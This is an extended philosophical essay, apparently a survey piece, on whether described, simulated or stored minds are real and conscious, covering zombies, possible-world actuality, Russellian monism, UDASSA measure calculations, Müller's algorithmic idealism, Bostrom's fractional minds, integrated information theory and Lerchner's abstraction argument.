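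Another exchange in the comments supports the parallel a little. Someone compared consciousness to life, which scientists have explained in terms of lifeless matter. Someone replied that we can define life without mentioning life, as molecules that copy themselves and build responsive containers around themselves, and nothing seems to be missing. Nobody can do this for experience. In a further comment, someone pointed out that "existence" is also hard to define this way, since attempts tend to end in lists of examples or in circles. But the same is true of "feature", and few people think there is a hard problem of features. Perhaps all our most general words are hard to define.

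### How does anyone know that they are real?

Suppose a friend asks Ada whether she is real. She looks at her hands, thinks for a moment and says "Of course". The log contains the sight of her hands, the thought and the answer. If the Ada in the log isn't real, her confidence is misplaced, even though she has exactly the same reasons for it as the living Ada. You have reasons of the same kind, so it is unclear how you could know that you aren't in a log.

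David Lewis considered a version of this question in "Anselm and Actuality" (1970) and *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986). As Bricker explains in *Concrete Possible Worlds*, Lewis took philosophers' talk of possible worlds to be literally true. He believed that there are many worlds and ours is one of them. He also held that "actual" works like "here". When Ada says "I am here" in her kitchen and her friend says it in Cairo, both are right, and neither place has a special property of hereness. Similarly, people in every world are right to call their own world actual. On this view, doubting whether you are actual is as silly as doubting whether you are here.

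Lewis thought this strongly supported his account. Imagine a thousand worlds, each containing an Ada with the same thoughts. If actuality were a special property that only one of these worlds had, all thousand Adas would still call themselves actual, and 999 would be wrong. An Ada who gave each possibility equal weight would put her chance of being actual at 0.1%. On Lewis's account, all thousand are right to call themselves actual.

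Lewis's view requires the other worlds to exist as concretely as ours does. It also supports described minds less than it may seem to. If he is right, a flesh-and-blood Ada lives in some other world and has her headache there, whether or not anybody here writes her log, and the log is only a description of her. Someone who doesn't believe in the other worlds can't rely on the comparison with "here", because on their view there is nobody elsewhere to use the word.

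In *Absolute Actuality and the Plurality of Worlds*, Bricker (2006) tries to keep the many worlds without Lewis's account of "actual". Bricker holds that a world is concrete in the sense that it is determinate in every qualitative respect, so a merely possible Ada has an exact number of hairs, unlike Hamlet. But he also holds that some worlds are actual and others merely possible, and that this difference in status is absolute and doesn't depend on who is speaking.

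That makes Lewis's question pressing again. A believer in absolute actuality could answer that "actual" means "having the status that I and my surroundings have", so nobody can be wrong to call themselves actual. But then a merely possible Ada is also right to call herself actual, so the word works much like "here", and she can still wonder whether her status is the better one.

Ada can't settle whether she is actual by pointing to her headache and saying that only actual people feel anything, because the merely possible Adas would say the same with equal conviction. If they think and talk just like Ada but feel nothing, they are zombies. So absolute actuality doesn't remove the puzzle about experience. Reality fluid has the same weakness, since an Ada with a tiny share of it would call herself real as firmly as an Ada with a large one.

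### Zombies can talk

A zombie's talk about its mind is easy to explain. Astral Codex Ten's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* describes zombies who read a sign that says "Paris in the the springtime" and, as people often do, report only one "the". The part of the brain that produces speech receives the corrected phrase, not the raw words. An observer would soon distinguish what the zombies can report from what they can't, and so reinvent the distinction between the conscious and the unconscious mind.

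That worries people who think real experiences are something more. In *Zombies! Zombies?* (2008), Yudkowsky attacks epiphenomenalism, the view that experiences exist but have no physical effects. If that view is right, Ada's pain doesn't make her say "my head hurts", and it looks like an extraordinary coincidence that she is right. In the same way, Chalmers's zombie twin writes the same books about consciousness as Chalmers, for the same physical reasons. Chalmers's classification of theories leaves other options open to someone who accepts the zombie argument. For example, experiences might affect neurons, or they might be what neurons are like from within.

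Yudkowsky turned the objection into what he calls the Generalized Anti-Zombie Principle. Roughly, if a change doesn't affect whatever makes you talk about your consciousness, you shouldn't expect it to end your consciousness. This supports the view that the running Ada is conscious, because a good simulation preserves the causal steps from her headache to her complaint. It doesn't support the same view of the log, which contains her complaint because the living Ada had a headache that morning. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about giant lookup tables. If a table produces sensible statements about consciousness, we should ask where its entries came from. When only the function is left, nothing causes the words, so the principle doesn't support that case either.

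Not everyone accepts that experiences need effects for us to know about them. Baysan's *Rejecting Epiphobia* defends epiphenomenalism against the charge that it makes self-knowledge impossible. Jessica Taylor, who wrote about encrypted minds, has since argued that causation isn't the important issue. Suppose a child playing Minecraft thinks that a monster, a creeper, blew up a building. A physicist could insist that only particles in the hardware cause anything. The child's belief would still match the game, and anyone who knows the hardware and the program could see how a certain state of the chips amounts to a creeper. Taylor thinks that our beliefs about our own minds are sound if mental states follow from physical ones in this intelligible way, and doubtful otherwise.

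The comparison with zombies fails for the belief that one is real, though Taylor's standard might seem to cast doubt on that belief because studying a description can't reveal whether anything fits it. A zombie world has people in it, so when a zombie Ada says that her head hurts, somebody has said something false. The log only contains a record that Ada says she is real, and printing it doesn't add a speaker who could be mistaken, just as nobody is mistaken when a detective in a novel insists on being a real detective.

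A defender of described minds will object that this assumes a description isn't enough for there to be a speaker. Moravec would say that the Ada in the function thinks and talks whether or not anybody prints her. But if he is right, Ada exists, and her claim that she exists is true.

| Case | Does anyone speak? | "I exist" | "I am conscious" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living Ada | Yes | True | True |
| Zombie Ada | Yes | True | False |
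| Described Ada, if a description isn't enough for a speaker | No | Nobody says it | Nobody says it |
| Described Ada, if a description is enough for a speaker | Yes | True | Depends on the theory of experience |

"I exist" is true in all of these cases, which is close to what René Descartes noticed when he tried to doubt his own existence. If zombies are possible, a zombie who says "I am conscious" is wrong, but even a zombie is right to say "I exist". Knowing that you exist won't tell you whether you are a brain or a program. You have reason to doubt that you are real only if some people exist, think and speak without being fully real, as Bricker's merely possible people do. That is a reason to avoid theories on which realness is a property that some existing people lack.

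### Does matter have an inner nature?

Russellian monism would fill both gaps at once. It starts from Russell's view that physics reveals only the structure of the world. Mørch argues that matter in itself, behind the mathematics, is experience. She compares the laws of physics to software, which needs hardware, and takes experience to be the hardware. Other Russellian monists say that matter's inner nature is something that can give rise to experience but isn't experience itself. This spares them from crediting electrons with feelings, but they still have to explain how experience comes from something without it, which is close to the original problem.

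If Mørch is right, a structure with no inner nature is only a description, so the function that nobody has written down does not have a headache. On this view, zombies seem possible because we imagine the structure but leave out the thing that has it. Experience also has a causal role, because it is the inner nature of the things that act on each other.

Mørch says that relations need things to relate, or else they are like a castle made of thin air. Conscious Entities objects that a thing may be nothing more than its properties, and that groups of properties can relate to one another without a core inside each group. Even if matter has an inner nature, we have experienced only our own, which gives us little basis for inferring a stone's. It is also unclear why being a thing should bring knowledge of what that thing is like.

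Taylor uses a story about a ghost to raise a different difficulty. The ghost pictures a huge number of small shapes, some of them coloured, which change in such a way that they make up our physical universe. Suppose the ghost pictures one person's brain entirely in shades of grey. That person has no experience of colour, but has the same brain structure as everyone else and describes sunsets just as warmly. We could then ask how any of us knows that we aren't that person. In this story, experience has effects, but our reports still don't depend on which kind of experience is there.

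The main difficulty is explaining how small experiences combine into large ones. In 1890, William James asked readers to imagine twelve men who each think of one word of a twelve-word sentence. However closely they stand together, nobody thinks the whole sentence. Ada's brain has more than $10^{26}$ atoms, and even if each has a flicker of experience, it isn't obvious why there should also be a single headache. The philosopher Philip Goff has turned the zombie argument against the theory by arguing that we can apparently conceive of all the tiny experiences without the large one.

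The ink in Ada's log and the computer that simulates her are also made of atoms. A Russellian monist needs a rule for how the experiences in her neurons add up to a headache, and that rule must also cover the ink and the computer. One commenter on the Conscious Entities post suggests Giulio Tononi's integrated information, which roughly measures how far a system works as a whole rather than as separate parts. But integrated information is a matter of how the parts affect one another. If it determines who has a headache, then the inner nature of matter supplies the raw material for Ada's pain, but structure still determines whether she is in pain, and we can still ask why that structure should hurt, as we can with any other structure.

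## Can a mind's measure be calculated?

In the late 1990s, Wei Dai suggested on a mailing list that we could calculate measure from the lengths of computer programs. Hal Finney, a programmer and cryptographer, developed the idea and called it UDASSA. According to the wiki page *UDASSA*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011.

The first half of the name stands for the universal distribution, which gives a weight to every string of bits. Take a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program, and choose its program by tossing a coin for each bit. A given three-bit program comes up one time in eight, and a given ten-bit program one time in 1,024. The weight of a string $x$ is the chance that the machine outputs it:

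$$m(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p) = x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

Here $U$ is the machine and $\ell(p)$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. If exactly three programs output a string, and they have 3, 5 and 5 bits, its weight is 1/8 + 1/32 + 1/32 = 3/16. Short programs contribute most of the sum, so orderly strings get far more weight than disorderly ones. A very short program can print a million zeros, but the shortest program that prints the results of a million coin tosses is almost always about as long as the list of results.

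The second half of "UDASSA" stands for the absolute self-selection assumption. Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* explains that, under this assumption, you should think of your present observer-moment (your experience at this instant) as a random draw from all observer-moments. The chance of drawing each one is proportional to its weight, which is therefore its measure.

### A universe and a locator

One program for Ada's state at nine o'clock lists that state directly. If it uses one bit for each of her 86 billion neurons, it contributes only $2^{-86{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ to her measure. Finney suspects that most of her measure comes from much shorter programs with two parts. The first part generates a universe in which people evolve, and the second finds a particular person there and outputs that person's state.

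Finney guessed that a program for finding a brain in our universe could be under 1,000 bits long, including about 300 bits to say where the brain is. The figure of 300 is about right, because the observable universe has room for roughly $3 \times 10^{83}$ brains, and 278 bits are enough to number that many places.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that describing the universe takes 500 bits and the locator takes 300. The whole program then has 800 bits and contributes $2^{-800}$. If an identical Ada lives on another planet, another 800-bit program locates her there, and the two together contribute $2^{-799}$. Doubling the number of copies therefore has the same effect as shortening the locator by one bit.

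Suppose that a locator could also find Ada's state in the dust, but only with a mapping a million bits long. That program contributes $2^{-1{,}000{,}500}$, which is smaller than the living Ada's contribution by a factor of $2^{999{,}700}$. The mapping is so long because it has to contain most of the information in Ada's state, as with Putnam's rock. The same goes for a tiny program that counts 1, 2, 3 and so on forever. It eventually prints a number that encodes Ada's state, but a locator would have to specify which number, and that takes as many bits as writing out the state.

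Boltzmann brains also get very little measure. If one forms at a random date with a billion digits, its locator needs over three billion bits for the date alone. There may be a vast number of these brains, but they are so thinly scattered that nearly every locator of that length points at empty space.

Stored minds do much better, because a program's weight depends on its length and not on how long it runs. A program could generate our universe, find the disk in the drawer and then run Ada itself. If the instruction to run the disk takes another 50 bits, and an encrypted Ada needs a 10,000-bit key, the numbers look like this:

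| Where the program finds Ada | Length of the locator in bits | Measure compared with one living Ada |
|---|---|---|
| One brain | 300 | 1 |
| Two identical brains | 300 for each | 2 |
| The disk in the drawer | 350 | $2^{-50}$ |
| An encrypted memory | 10,300 | $2^{-10{,}000}$ |
| The dust | 1,000,000 | $2^{-999{,}700}$ |

The encrypted Ada's measure may be higher than this. If the computer's memory also contains the public key, a short program could find the secret key by trying every possibility. That would take longer than the age of the universe, but the formula doesn't include running time.

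The log also has high measure, because a locator only has to find the right page. Finney includes records of a program's run among the things that have measure, and exact copies add to it. So if someone photocopies the log of Ada in the red room a million times, and the locators are all about equally long, Ada should expect to see red when she opens her eyes. Christiano (2011), in *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, however, requires programs to specify the causal relationships that make up a person's thoughts. A log has no such relationships between its pages, so on his version it may add little measure.

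### Finding the right branch

Quantum mechanics makes Ada harder to locate. In *Problems with the Universal Distribution*, Finney (2005) worried that a world that splits at every quantum event would be too big. Specifying Ada's branch might take more bits than describing her brain directly, and the two-part program would then lose its advantage. One possible solution was to suppose that a short program generates the apparent randomness of quantum events. In that case, the program's small seed, set before the Big Bang, would have determined which of our ancestors met.

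This worry seems exaggerated. The locator doesn't have to specify events that leave no trace in Ada's brain, because all the branches that differ only in those events contain her, and their contributions to her measure add up.

Christiano proposes a locator that picks a branch at random, with a probability equal to its squared amplitude. A branch with a squared amplitude of 1/8 then takes three bits to specify. This gives the Born rule, but only because Christiano puts the square into the locator. He argues that using the square makes the program simpler than using the plain amplitude, since the squares always add up to 1, while the amplitudes would need rescaling from moment to moment. This also partly answers Yudkowsky's complaint that the exponent could as easily have been 1.99999, because that number takes more bits to write than 2. Christiano doesn't claim to have explained the rule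 any further than physicists have explained their other laws.

### Slicing a computer in two

Suppose Ada runs on a computer two atoms thick, and someone slices it into two computers, each one atom thick, that both keep running her. Christiano uses this case to argue that hardware matters. If every computer running Ada counted equally, the slicing would double the amount of headache, and we would have to say when it doubled. Christiano finds no acceptable answer, because each layer might already have been able to run by itself before the slicing, and the thin computers might compare their results every second afterwards and destroy themselves if they disagree.

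Christiano concludes that the thick computer had twice the measure all along. One locator finds Ada in its upper layer, and an equally short one finds her in the lower layer. After the slicing, the same two locators find the two thin computers, so the total stays the same. He therefore gives up substrate independence, the idea that a mind's hardware makes no difference, and *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse* counts this as an advantage.

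It has strange results, though. Dai asked Christiano to imagine living in the thick computer and having to choose between moving to a thin one and a coin toss that might end the simulation. Both options halve the expected measure, but no one inside could notice the move. Finney tentatively accepted that large, slow minds have more measure than small, fast ones, and that uploading yourself to a tiny, fast computer could therefore be like taking a large risk of death.

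Ada's book would be an extreme case. The patient reader takes about 2.7 million years to work through one second of her morning, so a locator can specify the time far less precisely, which saves about 46 bits. If the locators were otherwise equally long, the Ada in the book would have nearly $10^{14}$ times the measure of the Ada in the kitchen.

These results depend on how the locator works. A commenter on Christiano's proposal suggests a locator that finds the computer at an early date and then tracks it. If the computer wears down from two atoms to one, the same instructions still track it, and Ada loses almost no measure. If the computer splits, the instructions need one more bit to specify which half to track, so the halves share the original measure.

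The two kinds of locator give different results for Ada's plan to win the lottery by copying herself. A locator that follows her from before the draw needs about 40 more bits to pick out one of the trillion copies, so the copies together have no more measure than a single Ada, and the plan fails. A locator that gives each copy's position in space doesn't need those bits, so the copies together have a trillion times the measure of a single Ada, and the plan works. The shorter kind of locator will contribute more to the measure, but nobody knows which kind is shorter.

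### Bostrom's fractions of a mind

In *Quantity of experience* (2006), Bostrom comes to the opposite conclusion about slicing without using program lengths. He argues that two brains in identical states produce two experiences. If they produced only one, copying a brain in agony would add no pain, and in an infinite universe, where every possible brain state probably occurs somewhere, nobody could ever cause any pain. Your brain might also start producing experience at 10:32 tonight, when it entered a state that had never occurred anywhere, and stop at 10:34.

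Bostrom then considers a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind. No current happens to cross the plane along the middle of each wire. Someone puts a thin sheet of insulation there and later moves the halves apart. He thinks the second mind appears when the insulation goes in. Before that, if something had blocked the upper half of a wire, current would have flowed around it through the lower half. Afterwards, the two halves could carry out different computations if they received different inputs. The thickness of the wires doesn't matter, since the strength of the signals plays no part in the computation.

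However, the insulation goes where no current flows, so it changes nothing that happens during the run. It is like the metal that Maudlin puts between the gears of Klara's copies. Anyone who doubts that adding the metal could end a toothache should also doubt that adding the insulation could create a second headache.

Bostrom's other case is a computer with unreliable parts. Suppose each logic gate gives the right output 99% of the time, and that this unreliability is part of its basic nature. About one in 23,000 runs of 1,000 steps will be free of errors. If a run happens to be error-free, has the computer run the program?

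A computer running a mind with a headache clearly produces the experience if its gates are perfectly reliable. It doesn't if the gates ignore their inputs, even if every output happens to be right. There is no obvious point between these extremes where the experience would suddenly disappear. Bostrom suggests that the amount of experience falls gradually as the gates become less reliable, so a computer might produce 0.85 of a mind. The headache wouldn't feel milder, but there would be less of it, in the sense that two identical brains have more of it than one. He also considers saying that such cases have no definite answer, and thinks fractions could make the vague idea of a mind more precise.

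A second way to calculate measure is based on how reliably one state leads to the next. The log would have no measure, because its states don't lead to one another, whereas on Finney's version it could have as much as the living Ada.

### Which universal machine?

All the numbers in UDASSA depend on the choice of machine. Let $V$ be a machine that checks the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, $V$ outputs a state in which Ada sees her kettle float off the stove. If the bit is 1, $V$ runs the rest of the program exactly as $U$ would. $V$ is universal because it can still run every program, but it gives the floating-kettle state a weight of at least 1/2.

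The weights that any two universal machines assign to strings match up to a constant factor. That is often good enough for mathematicians, who care about how weights behave as strings get very long, but the factor can be as large as we like. The choice of machine can therefore determine whether heads or tails is more likely on the next coin toss. Finney hoped that one machine would some day turn out to be the obvious choice. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, answered that we don't even know what a justification for choosing one would look like.

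Nobody can compute the weights exactly either. To find every program that outputs Ada's state, we would have to know which programs eventually stop, and no general method can determine that. Running more programs for longer improves the estimate, but we can't tell how much is still missing. Finney noticed that if measure determines what we experience, then an uncomputable formula affects us, which is awkward because he had just argued that we can't interact with anything infinite.

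UDASSA also gives zero probability to worlds that contain a hypercomputer, a device that could determine whether any program will stop. An ordinary program could produce any finite list of the device's answers, so no amount of testing would persuade someone who relied on the universal distribution that the device was a hypercomputer. Dai worried that people might build this certainty into an AI, which could then never revise it. He tried basing measure on the length of a structure's description in set theory, which covers much more of mathematics. But there are many versions of set theory to choose from, and something might exist that none of them can describe.

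### Identical people in numbered rooms

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that we would know what UDASSA implies even if we agreed on a machine. The shortest program for Ada may not divide neatly into a universe and a locator. Even if it does, we don't know how the locator would pick her out. It might list positions in space, or computers, or people in order of height, and each method would give more weight to different copies.

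Suppose Ada wakes twice, once in room 1 and once in room 2, and can't tell which waking this is. If the shortest locators happen to use room numbers, one of Carlsmith's examples puts 75% of the measure in room 1. She can then take a bet that wins $30 in room 1 and loses $70 in room 2, because

$$0.75 \times 30 - 0.25 \times 70 = 5.$$

But both Adas will take it, and together they lose $40 every time. Carlsmith sees no reason for Ada to expect to be in room 1, since the woman in room 2 is just as real and has exactly the same experience.

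Carlsmith grants that unequal weights have one advantage when there are infinitely many rooms. We can't give all of them the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite. UDASSA gives rooms with longer numbers less weight, so the total stays finite. An infinite universe does seem to require some unequal weighting, but that is a weak reason to weight rooms by the length of their numbers when there are only two.

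Carlsmith also asks why he isn't a quark, which ought to be easier to locate than a person. *Summary of UDASSA* raises the same problem about a table and the number 3. Finney answers that we should compare ourselves only with things of a similar nature and complexity, which is sensible but doesn't follow from the formula.

### Why Dai gave it up

Dai eventually rejected UDASSA, mainly because it seemed to give the wrong advice. In *against UD+ASSA, part 1*, Dai (2007) imagines that a mad scientist has trapped you in a computer and rolls a ten-sided die. If it lands on 0, the scientist makes 90 more copies of you. You then have to guess whether it landed on 0, and if you are right, your family outside gets financial support. All the copies run identically, so they give the same answer.

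If we count every possible result of the die as a separate universe, there are 91 copies of you in the universe where it lands on 0 and one in each of the other nine. By self-selection, you should be 91% confident that the die landed on 0. But if you answer "not 0", your family gets the money in nine universes out of ten. Dai would give that answer, and concludes that the number of copies doesn't matter here.

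Finney replied that this doesn't refute the probability. If the copies had lived for days and become 91 different people, it would be very natural to think you were probably one of them, but you would still bet the other way for your family's sake. Dai agreed, and asked why we should bother with a probability we then ignore.

Another member of the mailing list pointed out that the answer changes if the prize is something you would enjoy yourself, because the copying then multiplies the winners too. So the case shows that an observer-moment's measure doesn't always determine the best decision, but it doesn't settle whether observer-moments have measure. Dai moved on to updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses the best overall policy without first working out which copy it is, and came to think that measures could simply express how much someone cares about different outcomes.

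### Laws without a world

UDASSA gives weights to moments but doesn't connect them, so it doesn't settle the earlier puzzle of whether the original's share is a half or a third when three Adas are made in two steps. In *Law without law*, the physicist Markus Müller (2019) starts with the question of what an observer will see next.

In Müller's theory, an observer's state is a string of bits that contains everything in the observer's memory and present observations. The state grows by one bit at a time. Let $M(x)$ be the combined weight of all the programs whose output begins with $x$. Then the chance that the next bit is $b$ is

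$$P(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}.$$

The theory doesn't assume that planets, brains or laws of physics exist. Suppose an observer has seen 1,000 ones in a row. A program that prints ones forever is short, while one that switches to 0 at the next step usually has to contain the number 1,000, which takes about ten bits. So the chance of a 0 is very roughly one in a thousand.

Müller proves that regularities tend to last once they have held for long enough, if a computer can check them. He also proves that for any computable law, the chance that the observer's future will settle into following it is at least $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for the law. To such an observer, there will seem to be an outside world with simple laws, so Müller derives the appearance of physics from a rule about observers.

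For a law that takes 500 bits, the result guarantees a chance of only $2^{-500}$, and it applies to the long run. It makes simple laws better candidates than complicated ones, but it doesn't show that an observer will probably find a world like ours.

Müller counts only those predictions that hold for every universal machine. This avoids an arbitrary choice of machine, but the theory then gives no exact probability for the next bit. Müller compares this to the step from Newton's physics, which predicts definite events, to quantum theory, which predicts only their probabilities. Nature may work this way, but the theory wouldn't help Ada much if she wanted to know how likely the kettle is to float off the stove in the next minute.

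In *Algorithmic idealism*, Müller (2024) uses the theory to argue that you should never bet on being a Boltzmann brain, however many there are. On this view, you are your present state itself, not some unknown one of the brains that share it, and what happens next depends only on that state. For the same reason, switching off a simulation doesn't generally end the lives of the people in it, which is close to what Durham believes about his refuge in *Permutation City*.

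In the 2019 version, an observer can never forget anything, because every new state contains all the earlier ones. Müller calls this unrealistic and is working on a better model. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) originally made stronger claims for the approach, but a later revision describes it as an active research programme that hasn't yet settled the puzzles it addresses.

### What to expect and what hurts

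Müller says *Law without law* doesn't depend on any view of consciousness. Every string of bits counts as a state, and a very small share of them describe anything conscious. Müller also denies that physical existence is a property a state could have or lack. If that is right, we can't dismiss the described Ada as unreal, but the theory doesn't imply that her head hurts.

UDASSA has the same gap, because someone has to say which strings are experiences before anyone can calculate an experience's measure. The number 3 has a much shorter program than Ada and therefore a much larger measure, but nobody thinks it is conscious. Dai's method, as Finney explains it, starts by recording a brain during an experience and reducing the record to its essential pattern. It then assumes that any system with this pattern has the experience, which is already the structural view. A person who thinks that a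 headache needs neurons, or needs states that cause one another, would reject the method before calculating any measure.

An experience with a very small measure is still an experience. If the pattern in the dust is an experience, it has a measure of at least $2^{-1{,}000{,}500}$ from that source, and the Ada in the dust has a headache that feels exactly like the living Ada's. The calculation gives the living Ada an excellent reason not to expect her next moment to be in the dust, but no reason to think that nobody there is in pain.

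## Does experience depend on what a system is made of?

Dai's way of calculating measure assumes that any system with the right pattern has the experience. Many philosophers and neuroscientists reject that assumption, and some think a computer could simulate every neuron in Ada's brain without anyone having a headache. If they are right, simulating her brain isn't enough for her to feel one.

### Storms and sums

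Searle wrote in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched, and he saw no reason to expect a simulation of pain to produce real pain. He also imagined a man who opens and closes valves in a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. Answers in Chinese come out, but Searle thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. He allowed that materials other than neurons might support a mind if they had the same causal powers as a brain, and left it to science to find out which ones do.

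A commentary on *Minds, brains, and programs*, where Searle made this case, raises the question of how anyone could recognise a silicon mind without an abstract account of what it shares with ours. Searle probably needs such an account, but it needn't describe a program. For example, chemists can describe in the abstract what all acids have in common, even though a simulated acid won't dissolve anything.

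Simulating some things does produce them, though. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator adding 17 and 25 actually adds them and gets 42. So we need to know whether a headache is more like a sum, which a simulation can produce, or a storm, which it can't.

Searle (2002) points out that he and a computer can use the same method for long division, but he does it consciously and the computer doesn't. This shows at most that long division isn't enough for experience. When Ada divides 1,071 by 17 on paper, she also sees the digits, keeps a remainder in mind and perhaps gets bored. A simulation of her whole brain would include all of that.

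Ryota Kanai and Shuqin Ma answer the storm example in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*. Simulated water doesn't wet the computer, but it can make a simulated body float. In the same way, Ada's headache only has to hurt Ada. That helps only if the simulation contains someone who can be hurt, so Kanai and Ma distinguish four ways in which a machine might be related to her brain:

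- *Simulation.* Someone interprets the machine's states as representing hers.
- *Implementation.* Some mapping pairs the machine's states with hers, and the transitions match for every relevant input, not just in one run.
- *Realisation.* The machine implements her program, and the mapping uses distinctions that affect how the machine itself behaves, not groupings that an observer invented.
- *Duplication.* The machine also has the same physical make-up as her brain.

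A computer that simulates a brain doesn't duplicate it, but Kanai and Ma think what matters is whether the computer realises the brain's organisation. If experience depends only on the organisation a system has in itself, then whatever realises Ada's organisation has her headache. They admit that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The argument is useful because critics who reject it must say what a simulation lacks, and they have proposed several candidates.

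### Causal power over oneself

In integrated information theory (IIT), the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi starts from features that every experience seems to have and asks what a physical system would need in order to have them. According to *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), the system must "take and make a difference upon itself", and it must do so as a whole.

Take two units, each on or off, that copy each other at every step. Their present states fix their next states, so the next state has probability $p = 1$. Now cut the connection into the first unit and feed it random signals. The same next state has probability $p_{\text{cut}} = 1/2$, and the cut has cost

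$$p \log_2 \frac{p}{p_{\text{cut}}} = 1 \times \log_2 2 = 1 \text{ bit}.$$

If each unit had copied itself instead, separating them would have made no difference, because they would not have formed one system. In the full theory, the calculation compares every way of dividing a system, for causes as well as effects, to find the division that makes the least difference relative to its size. Under a rule called exclusion, among overlapping sets of parts, only the one with the highest score has an experience. A further quantity, $\Phi$, adds up the causal structure inside that set and measures how much experience there is.

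One example compares three devices that open a tollbooth gate after eight coins. Each has three on-off units and cycles through eight overall states. But the units affect one another differently in each device, so the first has a $\Phi$ of 21.01 and the second 3.64. The third splits into two smaller systems, because one of its units affects the others but isn't affected by them. A functionalist who looks only at whole states would treat the three as equivalent, but Chalmers wouldn't have to, since he requires the parts of a system to affect one another as the program's parts do.

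IIT conflicts more sharply with functionalism over ordinary computers. Tononi and the neuroscientist Christof Koch argue in *Consciousness* (2015) that simulating a brain doesn't create its experience, just as simulating a star doesn't bend space around the computer. The computer's real causal powers belong to its hardware, which Tononi and Koch describe as an aggregate of transistors and other simple systems with hardly any integrated information. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) works through small cases in which a basic stored-program computer perfectly simulates another system. By IIT's rules, the computer doesn't have the same experience as the system it simulates, whatever that system does.

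IIT doesn't require living cells for consciousness. *The Problem with Phi*, a critique of the theory, reports that Tononi and Koch would count an electronic device as conscious if its connections and dynamics were similar enough to a brain's. So under IIT, Ada could have her headache if she ran on silicon hardware, but probably not on the kind of computer people usually imagine running her.

The theory also accepts that disabling a silent neuron can change an experience without changing what any neuron is doing, which Maudlin found absurd. In a network of five units, switching one unit off left $\Phi$ at about 11 or somewhat higher. Fixing that unit so that it could never come on reduced $\Phi$ to 3.31, although every unit was in the same state as before. If the other neurons in a brain kept firing as before, the person would give the same report, so an experimenter who relied on reports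 would miss the change.

Some evidence from brains supports IIT. When researchers send a magnetic pulse into the cortex of someone who is awake, the response is widespread and varied. In deep sleep or under general anaesthesia, it stays local or becomes uniform. The cerebellum has most of the brain's neurons but contributes little to consciousness, which IIT explains by the fact that the cerebellum consists of small modules that work largely independently. But other theories can also explain such findings, and none of the findings comes from comparing a brain with a computer that does the same things.

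Such a comparison may be impossible. In 2019 Adrien Doerig and colleagues pointed out that one can replace a network with loops with a loop-free network that gives the same outputs, by using a separate set of parts for each time step. IIT gives the loop-free network a score of zero. Yet both networks would produce the same reports about their experiences, so those reports can't show that IIT is right to treat them differently. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) replies in effect that we should choose the theory that best explains human consciousness and then apply it to machines. That is reasonable only if the human evidence favours IIT over theories that have different implications for computers.

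Kanai and Ma also question treating a computer's hardware elements as its units. If a unit could be a combination of elements, the computer might have the right organisation at a larger scale. The exclusion rule would still allow only one scale to count, so the case against the simulated Ada depends heavily on that rule.

### Rhythms in the brain

The voltages of large groups of neurons rise and fall together, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the resulting waves. In *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that consciousness arises from such rhythms in living brains, and that artificial hardware is unlikely to reproduce them.

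The proposal has an advantage over older theories that identified each kind of experience with activity in a particular kind of neural circuit. Shiller (2023), in *Implementational Considerations for Digital Consciousness*, points out that dogs, fish and octopuses probably lack the circuits humans use, so those theories make it hard to attribute pain to these animals. Electrical rhythms are much more widespread, and Godfrey-Smith draws on research on animals as different as bees and jellyfish.

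But the rhythms might not matter to experience. Godfrey-Smith considers whether they are like the hum of an old computer, which changes with the workload but plays no part in the computation. Or they might help keep brain activity under control without contributing to thought or feeling. He says it isn't easy to show that they do more. One difficulty is that a drug that disrupts a rhythm usually also changes which neurons fire, so an experimenter can't easily tell which change affected the patient.

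If the rhythms contribute to Ada's headache by affecting when her neurons fire, a programmer can include them in $f$, and the simulated Ada has them in the only sense a functionalist requires. They threaten functionalism only if the electrical activity itself matters, apart from its effects on the rest of the brain. A chip could represent the wave without having it, since the program might track a wave that rises and falls ten times a second while the chip's voltages switch billions of times a second in a different pattern. Godfrey-Smith may be right that experience needs the real wave, but the correlation between rhythms and consciousness doesn't show this, because a brain always has both the wave and its effects.

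### Who turns voltages into symbols?

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, tries to rule out conscious programs without a theory of consciousness. Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind who writes in a personal capacity, argues roughly as follows:

1. At the scale of brains and computers, physical processes are continuous. A voltage passes through every value between 2.0 and 2.1.
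2. A circuit can settle at stable levels, such as 0 and 5 volts, but this doesn't make the levels symbols. Someone has to treat a whole range of physical states as a single "1".
3. Only a being with experiences can do this, because the concepts that symbols stand for come from experience. A program can group pictures of red things, but unless it has experienced red, it has only a label for the group.
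4. So computation depends on an experiencing interpreter, whom Lerchner calls a mapmaker.
5. So computation can't be what produces the mapmaker.

Lerchner supports step 2 with the example of a device that goes through a fixed series of voltages. The series is a melody under one key, the same melody backwards under another, and a list of share prices under a third. Nothing in the voltages makes one key the correct one. Giving the device a camera and limbs wouldn't help, since a weather model connected to live instruments is still a model.

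Most functionalists will object to step 2. The tollbooth accepts both worn and shiny coins, even when nobody is there. It groups the coins itself, in the sense that they have the same effect on what it does next. A computer's circuits likewise respond the same way to slightly different voltages. Lerchner would say this makes the voltage levels stable but doesn't make them symbols. But functionalists don't need them to be symbols for anyone. They think the right pattern of causes is enough for a headache, whether or not anyone calls one of the voltages "1".

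Someone could read the device's voltages as share prices or as a melody played backwards, but neither reading shows that the device's causal organisation depends on an observer. Reading them as share prices changes only their labels, and reading them as a melody may require a key built for that one performance, as with Putnam's rock.

Even if we grant steps 1 to 4, they show only that nothing properly counts as "computation" without an interpreter. The physical process inside the computer still happens without one, just as rivers carved canyons long before there were people to define a river, and that process might have experiences.

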